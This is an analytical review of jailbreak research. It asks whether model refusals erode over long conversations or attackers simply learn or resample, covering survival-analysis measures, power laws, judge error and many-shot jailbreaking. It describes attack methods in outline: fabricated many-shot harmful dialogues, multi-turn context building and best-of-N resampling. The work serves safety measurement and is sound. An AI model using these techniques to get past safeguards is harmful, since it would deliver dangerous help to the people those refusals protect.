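# Does safety wear down or does the attacker learn? Separating the sources of rising failure rates

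## What can make a model fail more often as attempts go on?

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, and researchers test the refusals by trying to get past them. A model that refuses a harmful request the first time often complies when somebody keeps pressing. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model press another for a harmful answer in conversations of up to 51 replies. Depending on the model and the request, 85–100% of first replies were safe, but only 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of fifty-first replies were.

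Either the long conversation made the second copy more willing to comply, or the first copy got better at asking. In many other studies, repetition alone could also explain the rise, because they count a test as failed after a single bad answer. More attempts then make a failure more likely even if neither side changes. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because the turn number, the accumulated user messages and the model's own earlier replies all grew together.

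OpenAI took the first view of its own product, ChatGPT, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave no figures, and it was writing about people in distress rather than people trying to bypass the safeguards.

### What the model reads, and what counts as a refusal

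The target model is the model whose safety is being tested. The attacker is the person or program trying to get a harmful answer from it. A turn is one message from the attacker and the target model's reply. An attempt is one try at getting the harmful answer, in the same conversation or a new one.

A refusal is a reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, however it is worded. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the replies by what they delivered, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially another 4%. A judge, either a person or another model, has to decide whether a partial answer counts as a failure.

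Some refusals come from a separate classifier that cuts off the target model's reply. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, distinguishes these from refusals that the model writes itself. Testers who query a commercial service may be measuring both.

The target model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message in the conversation, the model's own earlier replies and the output of any tools. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's service does not keep conversations in memory between requests by default, so the developer's program resends the whole history each time. OpenAI offers to store the history on its own servers, but OpenAI's *Conversation state* says that all earlier input still counts as input on every turn.

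A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns one text into another, stay the same throughout a conversation, so the model can't get tired. If a request fails the first time and succeeds the tenth time with identical wording, the difference comes either from the nine earlier exchanges now in the context or from chance. "Wearing down" can therefore only mean that the model's answer depends on its context.

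This makes the question far easier to study than with people. Anthropic's interface lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so an experimenter can invent a conversation history, hold it fixed, or delete it and ask again.

A longer context doesn't have to make a model less safe. A question that looks harmless on its own can be alarming given what came before it, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice this. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% for cases of harm to others. Anthropic warns that developers using Claude will get further refusals if they continue after a classifier's refusal without first clearing or editing the history.

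### Where each cause enters

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing attacks that run over several turns, use a notation that helps to keep the causes apart. Slightly simplified, it comes to two lines:

$$r_t \sim M(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

$$q_t \sim A(m_{t-1})$$

Here $q_t$ is the attacker's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, and $H_{t-1}$ is all the earlier messages and replies in the conversation. $M$ is the target model, $A$ is the attacker, and $m_{t-1}$ is what the attacker remembers. The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from". A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software usually picks among them by chance, so the same input can produce different replies. $m_{t-1}$ is distinct from $H_{t-1}$ because an attacker can remember replies from other conversations that the target model will never read.

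Erosion occurs when earlier context makes the target model more likely to comply with the same message. It acts through $H$, so researchers can look for it by holding $q$ fixed and comparing how often the model complies with a long history and with an empty one.

Adaptation is a change in what the attacker sends, caused by what they learned from earlier replies, so it acts through $q$. Someone reading ten different messages off a script also changes $q$ at every turn, but this isn't adaptation because the replies don't affect what they send.

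Resampling draws another reply without changing $q$ or $H$. If one reply in a hundred to some request is unsafe, an attacker who keeps resampling will probably get an unsafe reply, even though the target model is just as safe on the last draw as on the first.

The tester can also produce a rise unintentionally, for example through the choice of messages and cases. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on the same user messages, written for 500 three-turn conversations in which a user with serious symptoms declares a plan to self-medicate and keeps asking for drug advice. Unsafe replies went from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. No attacker learned anything, because every message was written before the first reply. But the second message never repeated the first, and among conversations that had begun safely, the share of unsafe second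 replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up. Some of the rise may therefore come from the messages rather than the growing context.

Selecting conversations that start well has a similar effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied how long models stick to a correct answer under pushback, and kept only conversations whose first answer was correct. That suits their question, but it means the failure rate starts at zero and can only rise. Jamil and Schmitt report that 61.4% of the conversations that began safely later turned unsafe. Some of this may be collapse, but as many as 46% of these conversations would have turned unsafe even if each conversation's risk had stayed constant, with an average across all conversations equal to the first turn's 26.4%.

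The judge is the other source of error on the tester's side. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred. Given fifty independent chances per request, it would report about 40% of requests as successfully attacked even if the target model never failed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2-7B, a small, older model from Meta. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests. A language model following a scoring guide counted successes for half of them, and an informal reading by hand found successes for about 42%.

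A judge's standard may also shift during a conversation. Salmani and Lewis suggest that an increasingly hostile context might influence how the judge scores later replies. This is the more troublesome of the two errors because it would raise the failure rate at each later turn and look just like erosion.

### Cumulative and per-turn measures

Most studies of attacks report an attack success rate: the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt within the allowed budget succeeds. For $n$ goals and up to $K$ attempts at each,

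$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{\text{number of goals with at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}}{n}$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. With the same attempts and the same judge, the rate cannot fall as $K$ grows. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, defines attack success rate differently, as the share of replies under attack that break the rules, so its denominator is replies rather than goals.

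The per-turn failure rate is the share of replies at a given turn that are unsafe, whatever happened earlier in those conversations. The hazard is the chance of a first failure at this turn among conversations that have had none so far. Li, Krishnan and Padman take it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use for time until death or relapse. With $T$ as the turn of the first failure,

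$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t)$$

If each goal gets one conversation, the hazards determine the attack success rate after $t$ turns:

$$\text{ASR}_t = 1 - (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t))$$

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tracks conversations for ten turns and treats those that don't fail as censored, because it is unknown whether they would have failed in later turns.

This example uses ten invented conversations, A to J, each with its own harmful goal. Each conversation runs for four turns, even if the model gives an unsafe reply before the last turn.

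| Turn | Conversations with an unsafe reply | First failures | Attack success rate so far | Per-turn failure rate | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | 20% | 20% | 2 of 10 = 20% |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | 40% | 20% | 2 of 8 = 25% |
| 3 | A, E | E | 50% | 20% | 1 of 6 = 17% |
| 4 | C, F | F | 60% | 20% | 1 of 5 = 20% |

Two replies in ten are unsafe at every turn, so the hazard stays around 20%, varying only because conversations come in whole numbers. The cumulative attack success rate still triples, and a reader who saw only that column might well conclude that the model's safety was wearing down.

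The hazard can fall while the model stays the same, or stay flat while refusals weaken, because the model tends to fail early on easy goals, leaving the hard ones for later turns. The per-turn rate avoids this problem if testers let every conversation run to the end, as Salmani and Lewis did. Testers who stop at the first success cannot compute this rate for the full set afterwards.

The measures also diverge in real data. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies from two Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful prompts, and repeated this under 49 settings that made the sampling more or less random. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many prompts, but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly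 above zero, which was enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

By the third turn, 71.6% of Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations had included at least one unsafe reply. The hazard, meaning the share of still-safe conversations that failed at each turn, rose from 26% at the first turn to 54% at the second, then fell to 17% (224 of 1,350) at the third. The cumulative figure does not show that the risk peaked at the first follow-up.

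### An attacker who builds up a context on purpose

Some cases are hard to classify. An attacker might spend several turns on harmless-looking exchanges, chosen to create a context in which the model is more likely to comply with the eventual harmful request. Zhang and colleagues describe many multi-turn attacks roughly this way.

The context matters here, because the model would probably refuse the same final message if it were sent alone in a new conversation. By the definition above that is erosion, even though neither length alone nor persistence caused it. The attacker's learning also matters if each message took account of the last reply, because the attacker needed those replies to know which context to build. Removing either the context or the learning may make the attack fail, so we shouldn't expect their shares of the blame to add up to 100% in a study.

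Zhang and colleagues distinguish attacks that plan the whole sequence of messages beforehand from those that write each message based on the conversation so far. A planned sequence can exploit erosion without any adaptation. If someone records a successful adaptive attack and sends the same messages to a fresh copy of the target model, it becomes a planned attack. It may still work without further learning, even though the attacker had to learn to find those messages. Properly separating the effects of erosion and learning requires an experiment that varies the context and the attacker's learning independently.

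The definition also has a problem when the final message is harmful only because it refers back to earlier text. The same message sent with an empty context is then a different request, so the comparison works only if the experimenter writes the request out in full.

### Why the answer matters

If refusals weaken as a conversation goes on, starting a new conversation or trimming the old one should help. But this kind of reset empties $H$ and leaves $m$ unchanged, so the attacker keeps anything they have learned while the target model loses its record of what the attacker was after. OpenAI has partly addressed this loss with safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations.

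The natural remedy for adaptation is to limit feedback, so that a refusal reveals little about what triggered it. This does not address erosion or luck, and it makes refusals less useful to honest users. For example, when one of Anthropic's classifiers refuses a request, the reply names the policy category concerned, which helps a developer fix a false alarm but could also inform an attacker.

Limiting the number of attempts gives attackers fewer chances both to adapt and to succeed by luck. Zhang and colleagues reduced attackers' interactions from as many as 50 to 10 and tightened the rules on retries and restarts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81% to 46%, while another's stayed between 24 and 25%. We can't tell from this comparison whether the first method did worse because it had fewer opportunities to learn or only because it had fewer chances to succeed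 by luck.

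## How much would failures rise if neither side changed?

Suppose an attacker sends a harmful request, opens a new conversation and sends exactly the same request again. The target model never reads the earlier exchange and the attacker takes nothing from it, so the chance of an unsafe reply is the same both times. Call that chance $p$. A safe reply then has chance $1-p$, and because the attempts are independent, $n$ safe replies in a row have chance $(1-p)^n$. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once:

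$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5%, the chance of ten safe replies in a row is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the attacker succeeds about 40% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. For any small $p$, an attacker who makes $1/p$ attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, even though the hazard stays at $p$ throughout.

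The formula holds only for fresh conversations. If an attacker repeats the request within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals become part of its input and could raise or lower $p$.

### Requests that differ

Models are far more likely to fail on some requests in a test set than on others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected 20 replies from each of four small open models to each of 876 harmful requests, without changing the wording. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label for 18–28% of the requests. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the labels varied on 89% of the requests about copyrighted material and on none of the 15 about self-harm.

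Larsen varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, so some of the variation came from the settings. But with the temperature fixed at 1.0, 23.6% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B still received more than one label across five replies. At temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable continuation, 5.1% did. The judge caused some of the changes by labelling inconsistently. Even 20 identical refusals don't show that the chance of failure is zero, because a request with a 1% chance of failure on each attempt would produce no failures in 20 attempts 82% of the time.

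These differences affect how the hazard changes from one attempt to the next. In an invented test set, the model fails on half of attempts for 20% of the requests (the easy ones for the attacker) and on 1% of attempts for the other 80%. At the first attempt, the pooled hazard, meaning the hazard across all requests together, is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. Half of the easy requests then drop out of the calculation because the model has already failed on them, while nearly all the hard ones remain. Easy requests now make up 11% of those left, so the pooled hazard falls to 6.5% at the second attempt.

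| Attempt | Easy requests as a share of those left | Pooled hazard | Attack success rate so far | Chance on hard requests that would keep the hazard at 10.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 6.5% | 16.6% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 3.9% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 21.9% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

Someone who saw only the hazard might conclude that the model was becoming more resistant, but no request has changed.

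The last column works backwards from a constant hazard. Suppose a study had found a hazard of 10.8% at every attempt, with the model still failing half the time on the easy requests. As easy requests dropped out, the chance of failure on the hard ones would have had to rise from 1% to 10% by the fifth attempt to keep the hazard constant. A flat pooled hazard is therefore compatible with a tenfold rise in risk on the hard requests, which make up four out of five. The per-turn failure rate would show this rise by increasing from 10.8% to 18%. Some regression models of the hazard are also designed to account for differences between requests.

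The formula for a single request also overstates the attack success rate when it is applied to the average chance across requests. An average of 10.8% would give a rate of 68% after ten attempts, but the true figure for this test set is 28%. Extra attempts at easy requests add little, since one success is enough, and the success rate on hard requests barely rises.

### Power laws

With a wider spread of chances, the success rate can go on creeping up for thousands of attempts. Researchers have often found that attack success rates after $k$ attempts roughly follow a power law:

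$$-\log(\text{ASR}_k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

Once most attacks have succeeded, the left-hand side is close to the share of requests on which the model is still safe. Under a power law, each doubling of the attempts cuts that share by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is odd, because the chance that the model is still safe on any one request after $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In attack data on 159 harmful requests, they found that each request followed an exponential curve, although the average across requests followed a power law for most of the models.

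Their explanation lies in how the chances are spread across requests. If $f(p)$ is the density of requests with chance $p$, the share still safe after $k$ attempts is

$$1-\text{ASR}_k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

After $k$ attempts, the model has almost certainly failed on any request whose chance of failure per attempt is well above $1/k$, so the share still safe depends on how many requests have smaller chances. In the simplest case, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share still safe is $1/(k+1)$, which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. The pooled hazard falls from 1/2 at the first attempt to 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third.

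More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if, for very small $p$,

$$f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$$

The converse also holds under mild technical assumptions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero. An even spread corresponds to $b=1$. When $b$ is below 1, requests are concentrated near zero and the share still safe falls slowly. At $b=0.3$, halving that share takes about ten times as many attempts.

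One model in the attack data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law, and the theory accounts for this. The model failed at least once on every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no large group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise in the average attack success rate, which rose faster than any power law would.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when language models made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, where there are no refusals to weaken. They suspect this is partly because test designers deliberately include problems of varying difficulty. We should therefore expect a power law in an attack study when the requests are varied, even if the model never changes.

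### Predicting many attempts from few

If the spread of chances determines the curve, measuring the spread should allow a forecast. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each request then behaves like a biased coin with its own bias, and the number of successes in $n$ attempts follows a Beta-binomial distribution. The researchers count the successes for each request, find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable, and extrapolate from $n$ attempts to a larger number $N$:

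$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If attackers have succeeded on 80% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, they should reach about 90% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^N$ for $N$ attempts, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as if it could never succeed, but these requests matter most as the number of attempts grows.

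*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a Beta-binomial model, but allocates more of its samples to the hardest items. For predicting the result of 1,000 attempts, its formula for the best allocation concentrates samples on items that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change as attempts accumulate. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but better by the fifteenth, because its successes were spread over more of the requests. The change didn't come from learning, since nothing carried over between attempts.

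*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that these curves are true power laws. It uses a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier. Each harmful request has its own barrier, each random alteration of the request adds another, and the chance of an unsafe reply shrinks exponentially with their combined height. The effective heights across requests roughly follow a bell curve, which makes the chances log-normal. A log-normal distribution thins out near zero faster than any power law, so the exponent $b$ should rise slowly as the number of attempts grows.

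In tests with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Eventually the curve became exponential. Biroli attributes this change, which other researchers had reported as a separate law, to the limited number of requests. Once the model has failed on nearly all of them, the curve depends on the hardest one left, and the curve for a single request is exponential.

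Biroli's model also made better long-range forecasts. Biroli fitted it to 100 random alterations of each request, with 300 replies to each alteration, and compared its forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 alterations, each tried once. On two of Alibaba's Qwen models, Biroli's model predicted the share of requests still safe to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model of Feng and colleagues, fitted to the same 100 alterations, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, however, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only when fewer than one request in a thousand was still safe. Biroli tested only language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the language model rather than to the request's wording.

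Both sides of the dispute explain the whole curve by fixed differences between requests. A success rate that departs from a power law is therefore no better evidence that refusals are weakening than one that follows it.

### Judge errors accumulate too

Nguyen and colleagues came close to the situation in these formulas when they sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. They sent every request on its own, with no attack applied, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In their main benchmark, with only one reply per request, the success rate was zero under all three of their judges. With 100 replies per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% under the refusal-phrase check, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under the stricter language-model judge.

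Even by the strictest of these judges, the success rate rose from zero to half while neither side changed. If all the requests were alike, a 0.7% chance of success per reply would be enough to produce that rise. The perfect score under the phrase check is much less informative, because some of the replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words related to the request. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase reflects harmful behavior that training had only made rare, and how much comes from sampling so much strange text that a judge wrongly counts some of it as successful.

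False flags accumulate by the same formula as real failures. With 50 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe replies would report successes on $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of requests to a model that never failed. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one safe reply in a thousand. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the errors were concentrated in replies to the same few requests, the judge would report false successes on fewer requests, just as the attacker above wasted attempts on easy requests.

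Judges' error rates can be much higher than 2% on replies that have been flagged as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human ratings of 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models under several attacks, including plain repeated requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. For plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from Google's Gemma 27B.

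The test left out every reply that the first judge had passed as safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to recognize, so it doesn't show that judges get half of all replies wrong. But flagged replies determine the cumulative success rate, because a single flag is enough to count the whole request as a success.

In one comparison, an attack that sampled very many replies had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. This correction lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged replies, since only one needs to be genuine. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

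In Biroli's study, one judge flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who checked samples without knowing the verdicts found that 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

### What a success rate measures

Chance, varied requests and judge errors make a difference between two attack success rates hard to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two rates should be compared only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the measured rates estimate them well.

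To meet the first condition, researchers have to state what counts as success, which harmful goals they sample from, what the attacker may do, and how they combine several attempts into one result. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would call a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

A published study of Llama 2 13B reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 replies per goal, and the second on a single reply per goal. With 392 replies, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

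Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts two attacks got, and the attacks' ranking reversed. Against Vicuna-7B, another small open model, an attack that sent a fixed message once per goal succeeded on 32% of goals. An attack that rewrote its message over several rounds succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The researchers then allowed both attacks at most five replies per goal, which left the rewriting attack with a single search. The fixed message succeeded on 66% of goals and the rewriting attack on 16%.

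The rewriting attack's score may have dropped only partly because it got fewer replies, since it also lost four of its five starting points. The fixed message's result is easier to interpret because only the number of replies changed, from one to five. If every goal had had a 32% chance of success on each reply, five replies would have raised the success rate to about 85%. The observed rate was 66%. We would expect a lower rate when goals differ in their chances of success, but with only 50 goals and no repeat of the experiment, some of the gap could be chance.

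The choice of requests can also undermine a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and found that many were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the harmless requests hasn't failed, but in the results these requests can't be distinguished from the easy ones in the invented test set above.

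The second condition concerns how well the measured rate reflects the true one, and here the judge matters most. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of replies are truly unsafe (this is not the $\alpha$ of the Beta distribution). The judge catches a fraction TPR of those, its true positive rate, and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the safe ones, its false positive rate. With one reply per goal, the expected success rate is

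$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge's errors can distort a comparison even when the same judge scores both sides. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are still 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These numbers arise if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe replies. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite a report that judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a failure and rarely made that error with other models.

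The same formula applies to early and late turns of one conversation. Imagine a model whose true failure rate stays at 5% and a judge that always catches 90% of failures. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies at the first turn but 10% at the tenth, perhaps because the replies are longer or the topic is darker, the measured failure rate rises from 6.4% to 14%. To rule this out, researchers need to check the judge against human ratings separately for early and late turns.

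### The baseline to beat

Any claim that context or learning raised the success rate has to start from what resampling would have achieved. For an attack with $K$ attempts at each of $n$ goals, that means sending each original request $K$ times in new conversations, with the same generation settings and the same judge. If $p_i$ is the chance that the judge flags a reply to request $i$, rightly or wrongly, the expected result is

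$$B_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

The baseline accounts for differences between requests because the formula is applied to each request before the results are averaged. In the invented test set, $B_{10}$ is 28%. If ten-turn conversations about the same requests succeeded 50% of the time, the remaining 22 percentage points would be due to erosion, adaptation or differences between the messages. Comparing the 50% with the 10.8% success rate of a single attempt would attribute 39 points to those causes. Mistakenly applying the formula to the average chance gives 68%, which would make it seem that the conversations had made the model safer.

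Researchers can estimate the baseline more precisely by drawing more than $K$ replies per request. If $c$ of $m$ replies are successes, the chance that a random selection of $K$ includes at least one is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{m}{K}$$

With 3 successes in 100 replies, for example, ten attempts would succeed 27% of the time.

This baseline is often hard to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests described above, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B and drew 50 replies to each. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each. On this model, the best attack reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. That study had compared its attacks with a single reply to each plain request, which succeeded 31% of the time. The 83% is not exactly comparable with the attack results, because Chouldechova and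 colleagues used a different judge and a very high temperature, but the attacks appear to add much less when compared with it than with the 31%.

An attack can succeed less often than the plain request. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the rewriting attack to one search, it succeeded on 8 of 50 goals. The unchanged requests, sent once each to the same model and scored by the same judge, succeeded on 12. A difference of four goals is too small to show that rewriting lowered the success rate, but the revisions had no visible benefit.

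In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared attacks at equal numbers of replies and found that most methods they tested did not consistently improve on their own first message. Similarly, in the human ratings from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, flagged replies from late in an attack were not clearly more harmful than early ones.

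Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the result for every request, so that readers can see which goals succeeded only because of the attack and which would have succeeded anyway. They also note that equal numbers of replies do not mean equal effort, since an attack may call other models to write or score its messages. To separate luck from erosion and adaptation, though, the attack and the baseline should get the same number of replies from the target model, because each reply is another chance for the model to fail and for the judge to make a mistake. But the judge's mistakes cancel only if it errs equally often on both sets of replies, so people need to check a sample of each.

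## Do refusals weaken when the context grows and no attacker reacts?

A many-shot prompt is one long prompt that imitates a conversation. It contains dozens or hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. The attacker writes the whole prompt in advance and sends it once, so they can't learn from the target model's replies. As long as testers score one reply per prompt, the attacker also gets no extra chances to succeed by luck. If the same final question gets a harmful answer more often after 256 examples than after five, the extra context must be the cause, which is erosion by the definition above.

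But adding examples also makes the prompt longer. The model might be imitating the examples, or it might handle long inputs badly.

### Many examples in one prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) began this line of research. During 2023, the context windows of leading models (the most text they can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to as many as 10 million. Anil and colleagues mostly tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from that year, and varied the number of examples in the prompt. On harmful requests, such as those about weapons or disinformation, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompt lengths, which reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers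 of Claude 2.0 and of several models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

Success rates reveal little while a model refuses nearly everything, so the researchers also used a more sensitive measure. For each final question $q^*$ they took a particular harmful reply $a^*$ and calculated how probable the model considered exactly that reply after reading $n$ example questions and answers. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over many questions and sets of examples:

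$$\text{NLL}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\right]$$

A lower NLL means that the harmful reply has become more likely. On every task the NLL followed a power law in the number of examples:

$$\text{NLL}(n) \approx C\,n^{-s} + F$$

Here $C$ sets the level at which the curve starts, $s$ sets how fast it falls, and $F$ is a floor. If $F$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, with slope $-s$ and an intercept that depends on $C$.

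In an invented case, the harmful reply is a single word, $C$ is 8, $s$ is 0.5 and the floor is zero. After one example, the NLL is 8 and the harmful reply has a probability of 0.03%. The probability is 14% after 16 examples and 61% after 256. If safety training doubled $C$, the attacker would need 1,024 examples to reach 61%. If training halved $s$ instead, they would need 65,536.

In this power law, $n$ counts examples inside one prompt, whereas in the previous section it counted separate attempts. Differences between requests explained the earlier curve and may still affect the shape of this one, but they can't make it fall, because the same requests appear at every prompt length.

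Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. Training models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot prompts of up to ten examples had the same result. Relabelling the speakers in the imitation conversation also moved the intercept but had little effect on the slope. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, so attacks on them needed fewer examples.

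Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, with a context limit of 8,192 tokens in their setup. They used 100 target questions per set and up to 48 examples. They made each longer prompt by adding examples to the shorter one, so the comparison didn't depend on a fresh selection of examples at each length.

They also had the model write replies, which another model judged. In the set that tested whether the model would insult the user, 2% of replies were inappropriate with no examples, 42% with four and 96% with 48. In one set of harmful questions, the figures were 5%, 4% and 44%. These counts matter because a falling NLL is weak evidence of erosion by itself. Examples also teach the model what wording to expect, which can make a particular harmful reply more probable while a refusal remains far more probable. *What Really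 Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Llama 3.1 8B, where the NLL fell steadily while the attack success rate stayed close to zero.

### How examples could undo a refusal

Language models can learn a task from examples in their context without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word. A many-shot prompt may exploit this by making "answer whatever the user asks" the task. Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense reasoning, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

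Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, propose a more specific account. They treat the model as a reader who is unsure which of several tasks produced the text so far, and who revises the probability of each task after every example, following Bayes' theorem. With two tasks, one in which the assistant complies (+) and one in which it refuses (−), the odds after $n$ examples of compliance are

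$$\frac{\Pr(+\mid n)}{\Pr(-\mid n)} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

The priors $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the probabilities of the two tasks before any examples. $P^+$ is the probability of such an example if the assistant is the complying kind, and $P^-$ is its probability if the assistant is the refusing kind. The efficiency $\kappa$ says how strongly each example counts, since a long, informative example may carry more evidence than a short one. If $w_n$ is the resulting probability of the complying task, the model's probability for another example of compliance is the weighted average

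$$P^+ w_n + P^-(1-w_n)$$

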